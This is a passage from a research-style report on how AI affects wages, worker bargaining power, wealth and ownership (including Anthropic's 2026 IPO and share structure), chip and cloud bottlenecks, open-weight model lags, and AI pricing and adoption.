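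The loss was largest for junior positions, at about 7.5%, and juniors over 40 were also affected. Mid-level positions lost 3.2%, and senior ones showed no significant change. The results held after Azar and colleagues accounted for remote work and for shocks to particular industries or firms. Some of the starting-pay data is estimated from job title, location and similar details, so the advertised wages are more reliable evidence.

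The share of exposed workers who moved to another job each year also fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of the earlier rate, while exits into lasting non-employment didn't rise. Azar and colleagues found that pay had less influence on whether these workers left. Across their whole sample, a 1% higher wage reduces departures by about 2.3%. In a standard model of wage-setting, that lets an employer pay about 82% of what a worker adds to output. If the response dropped to 1.5%, the employer could pay 75%.

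Workers could lose bargaining power while keeping their jobs, because someone who has no better job to go to can't credibly threaten to quit. Unemployment figures and layoff counts would not reveal this loss.

### How the results can all be right

The four main studies seem to contradict each other:

| Study | Comparison | Data up to | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makridis and Johnston | The same industries in different US states | 2024 | Up 3.9% | Wage bill up 4.8% |
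| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users | Two years after ChatGPT | No change in hours | No change in earnings |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More and less exposed US occupations, by age | June 2026 | 19% gap at ages 22 to 25 | No change in base pay |
| Azar and colleagues | More and less exposed US occupations in knowledge services | June 2026 | No clear change | Starting pay down 10.8% |

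Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. If an industry has 1,000 workers, 100 of them young people in exposed jobs, and those 100 become 89 while the other 900 become 950, total employment rises by 3.9% and the young group shrinks by 11%. Makridis and Johnston report the first figure and Brynjolfsson and colleagues the second, and both could describe the same industry.

The Danish comparison of chatbot users with non-users would miss a fall in the going rate for all copywriters, because both groups would lose equally. Azar and colleagues would detect that fall because they compare copywriters with people in less exposed jobs. Makridis and Johnston add that collective agreements cover about 82% of Danish workers, compared with roughly 12% of American workers, so Danish employers have less freedom to change pay quickly.

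Some of the positive wage results are also too small to conflict with the Danish ones. Using a separate census survey, Makridis and Johnston found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised hourly wages by 1.0% to 1.1% by 2023 and 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard can't rule out an effect of that size. The dates of the studies matter too. The two with the worst results for workers have data up to the middle of 2026, by which time AI systems had improved a great deal.

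The results on young people's pay are harder to reconcile. Azar and colleagues find sharply lower starting pay in junior jobs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no change in base pay. Lower starting pay takes years to affect the average for all staff, but most workers aged 22 to 25 started recently, so it should affect their average fairly soon. Makridis and Johnston find that wages rose more for people aged 22 to 30 (1.4%) than for older workers (0.95%). Makridis and Johnston's data end earlier and the samples cover different industries, which may explain the disagreement, but if it doesn't, at least one of these findings is wrong.

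Evidence from household surveys is inconclusive. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) cites work by Dominski and Lee, who found that rising exposure to AI was associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Their findings are closer to the payroll results than to the industry results.

### Evidence from other countries

Outside the United States, most research covers jobs and earnings, and hardly any measures how AI affects the division of income between workers and owners. Guarascio and Reljic's *AI and employment in Europe* found that employment in the European Union grew faster from 2012 to 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI. The gains were concentrated in the more innovative economies, including Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands. Almost all of this period came before ChatGPT, so the study shows that earlier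 AI didn't reduce employment in exposed occupations, but it provides little evidence about how language models will affect employment.

*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from several countries. In China, job advertisements shifted away from documentation and design, which AI can do more easily, and towards skills such as creativity and problem-solving. The review also reports that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. Poor countries may therefore see little direct displacement for now.

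The largest effects in their review are on online platforms where freelancers sell single pieces of work worldwide. Demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for AI-related work rose. Clients can stop ordering translations without dismissing anyone or negotiating with a union, so freelance work responds to a new technology almost immediately. Danish employers face collective agreements and have staff to keep busy, and the effect in Denmark was too small to detect. If AI affects employees elsewhere in the same way as freelancers but more slowly, the effects on them so far are small partly because firms take time to adjust and partly because AI could do little of most jobs in 2023 and 2024.

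## Who owns AI companies and who controls chips and computing

When income moves from wages to capital, it goes to whoever owns the shares, buildings and machines. In the United States that mostly means the richest tenth of households. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) presents its latest survey of what families own and owe. Barr (2026) used the survey to ask who would gain from AI in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*. EconoTimes reports from the speech that the top tenth hold nearly three quarters of all wealth. The top 1% hold about a third, worth nearly $60 trillion, and the bottom half hold about 2%. A household needed $16.3 million to be in the top 1%, while the median household had $215,000.

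### Who owns shares

Middle-class families have much of their wealth in their homes, and AI does little to raise the value of homes. Households between the bottom half and the top tenth own only 17% of publicly traded shares by value. The bottom half own too little of anything to hold much of the rest, so the top tenth must own roughly four fifths.

Only 19.0% of families owned shares directly in 2025, and their typical holding was $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). If AI raised all share prices by half, a family with that holding would gain $15,000, while a household with $10 million in shares would gain $5 million.

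Most of the rise in US wealth concentration since 1989 came before the AI boom. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's quarterly wealth accounts, in which the top 1% held 22.8% of wealth in 1989, 30.9% at the end of 2024 and 32.5% in the middle of 2026. Their share has grown more than four times as fast since the end of 2024 as it did on average before then, but eighteen months is a short period, and a fall in stock prices could reverse much of the change.

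Ordinary people also own capital through pension funds and through index funds, which buy a little of every large company. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech from July, used a different Federal Reserve series, in which the top tenth hold 59% of wealth, compared with three quarters in the survey. The series counts pensions that employers have promised to pay, which the survey leaves out of net worth, and this probably explains part of the difference. The bottom half still hold less than 3% of wealth in that series.

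How much people share in a boom also depends on their type of pension. A retired teacher with a fixed pension gets the same cheque even if the fund's AI shares triple in value. The gain goes to the employer, or to the taxpayers who would otherwise have to top up the fund. Someone with a personal retirement account gains in proportion to what the account holds.

### The Anthropic share sale

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, a record for an initial public offering, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to about $85 by the next afternoon.

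Anthropic's seven founders each have roughly 239 million shares. In *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculates that at $85 a share, these stakes are worth about $20 billion each and $142 billion together. Employees had options to buy about 1.8 billion shares at an average price of $2.91, and they had more than 1.1 billion shares in other forms. An average option was worth about $94 at the close of the first day of trading.

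The founders and some 5,300 employees together had about $433 billion. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, cites an analysis by the investor Steven Rattner that found this was more than the bottom third of American households own. Fore puts the total at about $350 billion after the share price slipped to $88, but the share counts imply nearly $400 billion.

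Rattner's comparison is striking partly because the poorest third own so little. Herbst puts the total wealth of these 45 million families at $432 billion, an average of $9,600 each, and many owe more than they own. How ownership is divided within the company may be more relevant to power. The investment firm Hill estimates that 598 employees, not counting the founders, have at least $100 million each, which is enough to fund a political campaign or a think tank.

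These employees received their shares as pay, so some of Anthropic's gains went to workers. Jackson and Kanik's model has a similar result, in which AI builders gain relative to all other workers. But such workers are very few, and they now own capital too.

Published valuations of Anthropic range from $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, mainly because people count its shares differently. At $83 a share, the 13.3 billion shares already issued are worth $1.1 trillion. Adding the employees' 2.9 billion shares and the 1.5 billion that Amazon could get by converting its loans brings the total close to $1.5 trillion. The founders own about an eighth of the issued shares.

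### Income without votes

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, more than twice what the founders have between them. Lichtenberg (2026) puts the two companies' paper gain at roughly $260 billion in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Almost every index fund holds both companies, so the argument about pension and index funds should be strongest here.

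If the whole gain went to American households in proportion to their holdings of publicly traded shares, including those held through funds, the households between the median and the top tenth would get 17% of it, or $44 billion. There are about 54 million of these households, so each would gain around $800 on average. The true figure is lower because foreigners also own some of Amazon and Google.

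None of this money comes with a vote at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out several classes of shares, which separate the right to income from the right to vote:

| Holder | Right to income | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, through one special share | None from this share | 50.1% on most matters |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes most of the board |
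| Public investors | Yes | One per share |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None |

A pension fund that bought every Anthropic share on public sale would still have less than half the votes. The seven founders and the trustees control the company, and Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested experts. The trust limits the founders' power because they can't choose most of the directors. But it doesn't give the public any control, since neither voters nor ordinary shareholders choose the trustees.

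The founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledges are not legally binding. Even if the founders honor them, they could still control a majority of votes, because those votes come from a separate share with no claim on income.

Anthropic's structure is unusual, but founders of other technology companies, such as Meta, also hold a far larger share of the votes than of the stock. Index funds don't give savers much control either, because the fund's managers usually cast any votes the shares carry. Broad ownership is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that AI will concentrate income than against the claim that it will concentrate control.

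### From lithography to the cloud

An AI company can depend on whoever supplies its computing capacity, even if that supplier has no votes in the company. Making that capacity takes several steps. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. Chip makers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, use these machines to produce accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, mostly to Nvidia's designs. Packaging plants then join each processor to stacks of fast memory, and cloud companies put the finished chips in data centres and rent them out.

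Akimitsu scores these steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of squared market shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture:

| Step | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium production (a metal used in chips) | about 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Most advanced lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
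| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of leading models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

One firm does close to 90% of packaging work, which alone adds about 8,100 points (90 squared) to the concentration index. The other 10% of the market can add at most 100 points, however many firms share it, so the index can fall substantially only if the leader loses market share. If the leader's share dropped to 60% and a single rival took the other 40%, the index would be 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200, which is still very high.

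Akimitsu argues that the danger at these bottlenecks is losing the input, not paying more for it. If a metal makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold price rise makes the chip only 0.9% more expensive. But if the supplier stops selling, nobody can make the chip. A supplier in this position can threaten to cut off buyers much more easily than it can capture a large share of world income.

The threat to restrict supply usually comes from a government. China produces almost all the world's gallium and dominates the refining of several other minerals. The United States and its allies control the lithography machines and the most advanced chips, and their export controls restrict China's access to both. Chinese AI developers have less compute than American ones largely because of these controls. Competition authorities can do little about bottlenecks in other countries, so governments respond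 with export controls and subsidies of their own.

Some of these positions may last longer than others. Akimitsu finds that, for every mineral with known reserves, the deposits are spread over more countries than the refineries. Gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so other countries could produce it if they paid for the plants. Building a rival to ASML's best machines would be much harder. A country that restricts supply to put pressure on others also gives its customers a reason to find another source.

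### Landlords who own part of the tenant

Cloud platforms score well below the index's 1,800 threshold for high concentration. That score may overstate how competitive the layer is, because the index counts only each company's sales in one market and leaves out the other ties between the companies.

Lichtenberg describes several of these ties. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Together, these commitments come to about $27 billion a year. In 2023, customers who bought Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds supplied 11% of Anthropic's revenue, and between January and September 2026 they supplied about 44%. The cloud companies keep a fee and also sell competing models. Anthropic warns investors that these companies may put their own need for computing first, and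 may learn things about its business that help them compete.

Amazon and Google therefore have no votes at Anthropic, but they could still do it great harm. Doing so would also hurt them, because Anthropic is a large customer and they have invested in it. Anthropic can also use the competition between them to bargain, which it couldn't do with a single supplier.

Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that the way companies now improve AI leads to concentration, because better models need more chips and data, and the companies that already have the most of both move further ahead. Barr said in July that AI can help develop the next AI, which might give the leaders a bigger advantage than earlier computer companies had.

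This explains why few companies can afford to train the largest models, but not why those few would stop competing with each other. According to IANS's *US* (2026), Barr said in his November speech that competition among AI companies had so far kept access relatively broad.

### Industries that use AI

Most companies will only buy AI rather than develop it, but AI could still help the largest of them drive out the rest. In 2024, Tania Babina and colleagues found signs of this in American data from 2010 to 2018. Large firms were more likely to invest in AI and grew faster when they did, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

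Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, repeated the comparison and extended it to 2025. They estimated how much a firm invests in AI from the share of its job adverts that ask for AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, a one-standard-deviation larger rise in an industry's share of such adverts was associated with a gain of 8 percentage points in the biggest firm's share of sales and a rise of about 30% in the concentration index, for example from 1,500 to 1,950.

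From 2019 to 2025 the link disappeared. The same difference in AI adverts went with a rise of only 0.6% in the index, with a margin of error of about 8% either way. A small effect in either direction is still possible, but one as large as before is very unlikely.

Some of the change may come from Firooz and colleagues measuring AI use through job adverts. Before ChatGPT, a firm that wanted AI usually had to hire specialists. Now an estate agent can use it every day without advertising an AI job, so the adverts miss many smaller users. They still have some use as a measure, since markups rose with them in both periods, by about 5% and then 4%.

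### Why concentration might rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. Large firms adopt first because they can spread this cost over more sales. When AI gets cheaper, firms that already use it cut their costs and take customers from the rest, which raises concentration. The lower price also leads some smaller firms to adopt AI and win customers back, which lowers concentration. The first effect is stronger while few firms use AI, and the second becomes stronger as use spreads.

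A simple example has one large firm with 28% of sales and nine small ones with 8% each, which gives an index of 1,360. Suppose adopting AI raises a firm's sales by half:

| Firms using AI | Large firm's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1,360 |
| The large firm | 37% | 1,800 |
| The large firm and five small ones | 31% | 1,526 |
| All ten | 28% | 1,360 |

The second row alone would suggest that AI concentrates industries, but comparing it with the fourth row would suggest the opposite.

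In Firooz and colleagues' model, fitted to American data, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. They put current use at about 18%, so they expect concentration to fall from now on. That margin is narrow for such an important prediction. If the true peak were at 25%, concentration would keep rising as more firms adopted AI.

Another explanation is that the kind of AI matters more than the number of users. Firooz and colleagues cite work by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, who found that cheaper computing helped large firms with plenty of data, while the advances behind language models helped smaller firms that had used little AI. If that is right, concentration could rise again whenever a new technique gives an advantage to firms with their own data.

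It is also uncertain whether AI caused the earlier rise in concentration. A firm that is already overtaking its rivals has more money to spend on AI specialists, which would produce the same correlation. A study by Lu, Phillips and Yang found that AI use and concentration also rose together in China, but it doesn't show which came first.

Falling concentration wouldn't necessarily help workers or customers. In the model, cheaper AI keeps raising the average markup even after concentration starts to fall, because firms keep part of the savings. Owners as a group could take a larger share of income even as small firms regain market share.

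### Profits and political control

A company can also have a large market share without making much profit. Four companies with a quarter of the market each could undercut each other until most of the gain went to their customers. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that Anthropic had only just started making an operating profit, on thin margins, while committing to spend hundreds of billions on computing. The founders' wealth therefore depends largely on investors' expectations of profits that the company hasn't made yet. Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 and had fallen to about $85 by the next day, which cut the value of each founder's stake by roughly $6 billion. Each founder also received about $280 million by selling shares in the offering, and they keep that money whatever happens to the share price.

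A company that controls a bottleneck doesn't have the powers of a government. It can raise its prices, turn customers away or pay lobbyists, but it can't tax, conscript or arrest anyone, and a government can give it orders. ASML, for example, has no competitor in the most advanced lithography. Chinese chip makers want its best machines, but ASML can't sell them any because the Dutch government won't grant an export licence.

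## Open models, falling prices and the spread of use

Companies that sell AI models have dozens of rivals, unlike ASML, which has none for its best machines. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47 and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453, according to a 2026 policy brief on AI markets by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. People who expect competition to pass AI's gains on to its users cite numbers like these.

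### Why the leader may not stay ahead

Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than two. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question costs very little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer.

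*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) replies that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. By its rough figures, a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run brings in more than $10 billion in revenue, which leaves room for several firms.

They also argue that latecomers can catch up at low cost. By one estimate they cite, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million two years later. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a paper on V3, a much better model that cost just over $5 million to train. That sum excludes the research done before the final training run, but anyone who follows the published method can skip much of it.

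Models also improve slowly as spending rises. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's errors by 10%. A rival that spends a tenth as much as the leader would then make only 11% more errors. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do yet.

User data could still protect a leading developer, because more users supply more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib think this matters less now that developers improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. However, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. A company that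 gives its model away sees less of this feedback, because other companies run the model.

Goldstein and Salib illustrate their view with a scenario for 2045. The world economy has grown 10% a year to $672 trillion, and four AI companies each have revenues of $10 trillion, which together equal about 6% of world output. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about the same as American grocers'. Each company earns a profit of $100 billion, and their combined profit equals 0.06% of world output. With margins of 30%, their combined profit would be $12 trillion, or 1.8%. The scenario leaves out chips and cloud computing, and Goldstein and Salib accept that a monopolist there could take the surplus instead.

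### What buyers pay

Developers charge software companies by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price of a million tokens at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026.

Such comparisons mix good models with bad ones. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives a closer comparison, between two models from the same company. In July 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the price of GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna scored higher on 9 of 23 tests and lower on 14. It did better on most of the tests that resemble professional work, but on recalling details from very long texts it scored 41% against GPT-5.5's 82%.

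Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling depend a lot on how economists hold quality constant. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) estimates a fall of about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. Following the same models over time gives a fall of only 7% a year, because developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. The gain comes from better models that cost about as much as the old ones.

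A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per task. AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, use far more tokens than a chatbot does. If the price per token halves but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs five times as much. Zhu finds that the data don't establish that the price of a completed task has fallen, after adjusting for quality.

Buyers also spend much of the saving on better models. *LLMs werden radikal billiger* cites a study in which the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. According to a talk summarised in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), prices weighted by use had stayed fairly flat.

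Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because a monopolist whose costs fall will usually cut its price too and keep part of the saving. Turnover among the leaders is better evidence, because a secure monopolist wouldn't keep losing the lead. The OECD tracks which developers offer the best model at each price. The number of these developers rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a developer typically keeps its place for only a few months.

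### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models put particular pressure on prices because any company with enough chips can run one and sell access to it. This pressure is stronger when open-weight models perform nearly as well as the best closed models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones on an index that combines many tests. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open model to when the open model's weights became public. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

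By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out. The lag grows by one day every day until the next release, so measuring it only on release days understates how far behind open models usually are. If a new open model appeared every 90 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the lag would range from 64 to 154 days and average 109.

The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day from January to late May 2026. It also allows for uncertainty in the scores by repeatedly redrawing the test results at random. An open model counts as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the draws. By this rule, open models lag closed ones by four months on average, or six months if the open model's actual score has to be higher.

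The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of Epoch's index that covers only this field. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

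Open models are also further behind on tests that their developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects. If the same ratio held for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its three-month lag would be five to six months on private tests.

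| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The sources disagree about whether open models are catching up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap shrinking from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. A single release can change the gap considerably. DeepSeek's V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024, and its R1, released a month later, was 130 days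 behind by Raschka's count. If AI were concentrating in the hands of a few developers, open models should have fallen steadily further behind, but so far they haven't.

### A tenth of the price, a quarter of the use

Most buyers do not seem to have switched to open models, though these are much cheaper and may be only a few months behind. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers sales through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach many models. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, but they accounted for less than 30% of tokens, according to a passage from the study in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. The investor Tunguz (2025) puts their share on OpenRouter at 22% to 25% for most of 2025, with a brief peak of 35%.

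Their share of the money is much smaller. If open models supply 25% of tokens at a tenth of the price, their share of spending is:

(0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1) = 0.032

That is about 3%. The estimate is rough because buyers don't use open and closed models of equal quality, but it is hard to reconcile with Goldstein and Salib's scenario of profit margins around 1%. Buyers who saw the models as interchangeable would not pay ten times as much. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) concludes that models differ enough for their providers to keep some power over prices. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, although more firms now use several.

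The marketplace data probably understate the use of open models because they exclude firms that run models on their own machines, which only open models allow. An open model can also hold down a closed model's price without winning many customers, if the closed model's developer fears losing customers to it.

The best open models aren't always cheap. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. Moonshot held back the weights for the first 12 days, so it had no competition from other hosts. Other companies can now run the model and undercut Moonshot's price.

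Interconnects describes a pattern that fits these numbers. The price of a task drops sharply once an open model can do it, while the best closed models become able to do more valuable tasks, for which customers pay extra. If this continues, competition will keep making old abilities cheap, but closed developers will keep earning high margins on new ones.

### Who uses AI

ChatGPT alone had over 900 million weekly users in early 2026, or about one person in nine. No earlier technology for office work reached so many people in just over three years. Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. Firooz and colleagues estimate that about 18% of American firms now use it.

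*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to large organisations, to the financial accounts of American public companies. Companies that had bought it were larger and more valuable than those that had not, and spent more on research and administration. Total output from the product grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of that growth came from organisations that already had it, so the gap in use between early buyers and firms that had not started was widening.

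Within these organisations use was more even. It covered all kinds of jobs, and early-career staff sent many more messages than senior staff.

The study doesn't count personal accounts or cheaper plans, so it exaggerates the advantage of large firms if small ones rely on them. It also counts a company that buys only from Anthropic or Google as a non-user. Its authors either work for OpenAI or did the research as paid contractors.

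Across countries, access to AI has spread much further than control over it. The OECD expects countries without their own AI developers to become more productive by using foreign models, but to get little of the profit from developing them. Many languages still lack support from most models, and models perform much worse in others than in English. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves about 18% for countries with roughly four fifths of the world's people. A clinic in Kenya can send its questions to a data centre in Virginia, but the American government or the data centre's owner can cut it off.

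In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread the way electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow changes in organisations, laws and habits to limit AI's effects in the same way, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A developer with a sudden technical lead couldn't quickly turn it into control of the economy, because customers would take years to adapt and rivals would catch up in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting powerful models to a few developers, because everyone else would then depend on those few.

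The rapid growth of ChatGPT doesn't refute this, because sending messages to a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital. Chatterji and colleagues write that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work. The argument is weaker if adoption is uneven as well as slow, and large firms seem to be adapting first. It is also weaker for a developer that uses AI for its own research or a government that uses it for surveillance, since neither has to wait for customers to adapt.

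### What the lag leaves out

All these lags compare publicly available models. Developers usually finish a model some time before they release it, and Epoch AI notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. If the best closed model is already three months old when it comes out, a public lag of three months means an actual lag of six. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to everyone else on 13 October. That delay was short, but the OECD warns that such selective access could favour large companies that are already ahead.

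Public models are a fair guide to a company's profits from sales, because it can't charge customers for a model it hasn't released. But in the takeovers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, a small group keeps the best systems to itself, which a comparison of public models would not reveal.

Downloading a model also doesn't provide the means to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they take up 3,000 gigabytes, more than 90 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card. Most users will therefore rent the model from a company with a data centre, so they will still depend on chips and cloud computing. Smaller models reduce this dependence. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models that run on a consumer graphics card match the best closed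 models within a year.

The supply of open models depends on companies that choose to give away expensive models, and they can stop. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, when the model was 71 days behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's records list Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. According to Interconnects, the future of open models is mainly a question of economics, because developers need revenue from AI to pay for the next model.

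Governments can stop open releases too. The best open model is Chinese, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. If China banned the export of model weights, or the United States banned the use of Chinese models, American users of open models would fall about three months further behind. The case for such rules is getting stronger. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A developer can't take back weights people have already downloaded. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models does not yet cover open ones.

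### What three months is worth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. If a follower is on the same path but some months behind, the leader's tasks are longer by a factor of:

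2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

For a lag of three months this is 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8. When the leader reaches 27 hours, the follower can do tasks of 15 hours. The same lag has very different effects at other speeds:

| Doubling time | Leader's tasks compared with the follower's | Follower's task length when the leader reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times as long | 23 hours |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times as long | 15 hours |
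| 1 month | 8 times as long | 3.4 hours |

By Goldstein and Salib's reasoning, if AI progress continues at today's pace, a leading company could charge monopoly prices for tasks that take a person between 15 and 27 hours, because an open model can do the shorter ones. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every month, the range would widen to between 3.4 and 27 hours, which covers most projects that take a person between half a day and half a week.

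At today's pace, a lag of six and a half months, like the one in cybersecurity, means the leader can complete tasks 3.5 times as long as the follower can. If the length of tasks that models can complete in that field grows at the same rate, the follower would manage tasks of about 8 hours.

The table assumes the lag stays at three months while progress speeds up. The lag could shrink, because followers can use AI in their research and copy what the leaders publish. It could also grow if the leaders automate their research with models they never release and chips the followers can't get. For prices, a gap that closes every few months is tolerable, since buyers only have to wait. But a group that wanted to seize power would need its advantage only once, and being ahead by a factor of eight for three months might be enough.

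## Experiments on who gains from AI and whom it persuades

One person can gain much more than another from using the same AI model. To measure this, economists give AI to some people before others, or to a random half of a group, and compare how they do. Political scientists use similar experiments to measure how much chatbots can change people's minds.

### Where weaker workers catch up

The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant at different times, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The sample was 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a research review. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) reports that novices resolved 35% more problems with the assistant, while the best agents gained almost nothing.

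The weaker agents began to write more like the best agents, so the assistant seems to have passed on what the best agents already knew. This helps newcomers, but it also lets the company use the best agents' methods without depending on them. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, people lose bargaining power in the same way when head office gets knowledge that only they used to have.

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran a randomised experiment in early 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, and half of them could use ChatGPT for the second. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders who didn't know who had used it rated their work 18% higher.

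The weaker writers improved most. The correlation between how well people did on the first task and on the second was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.

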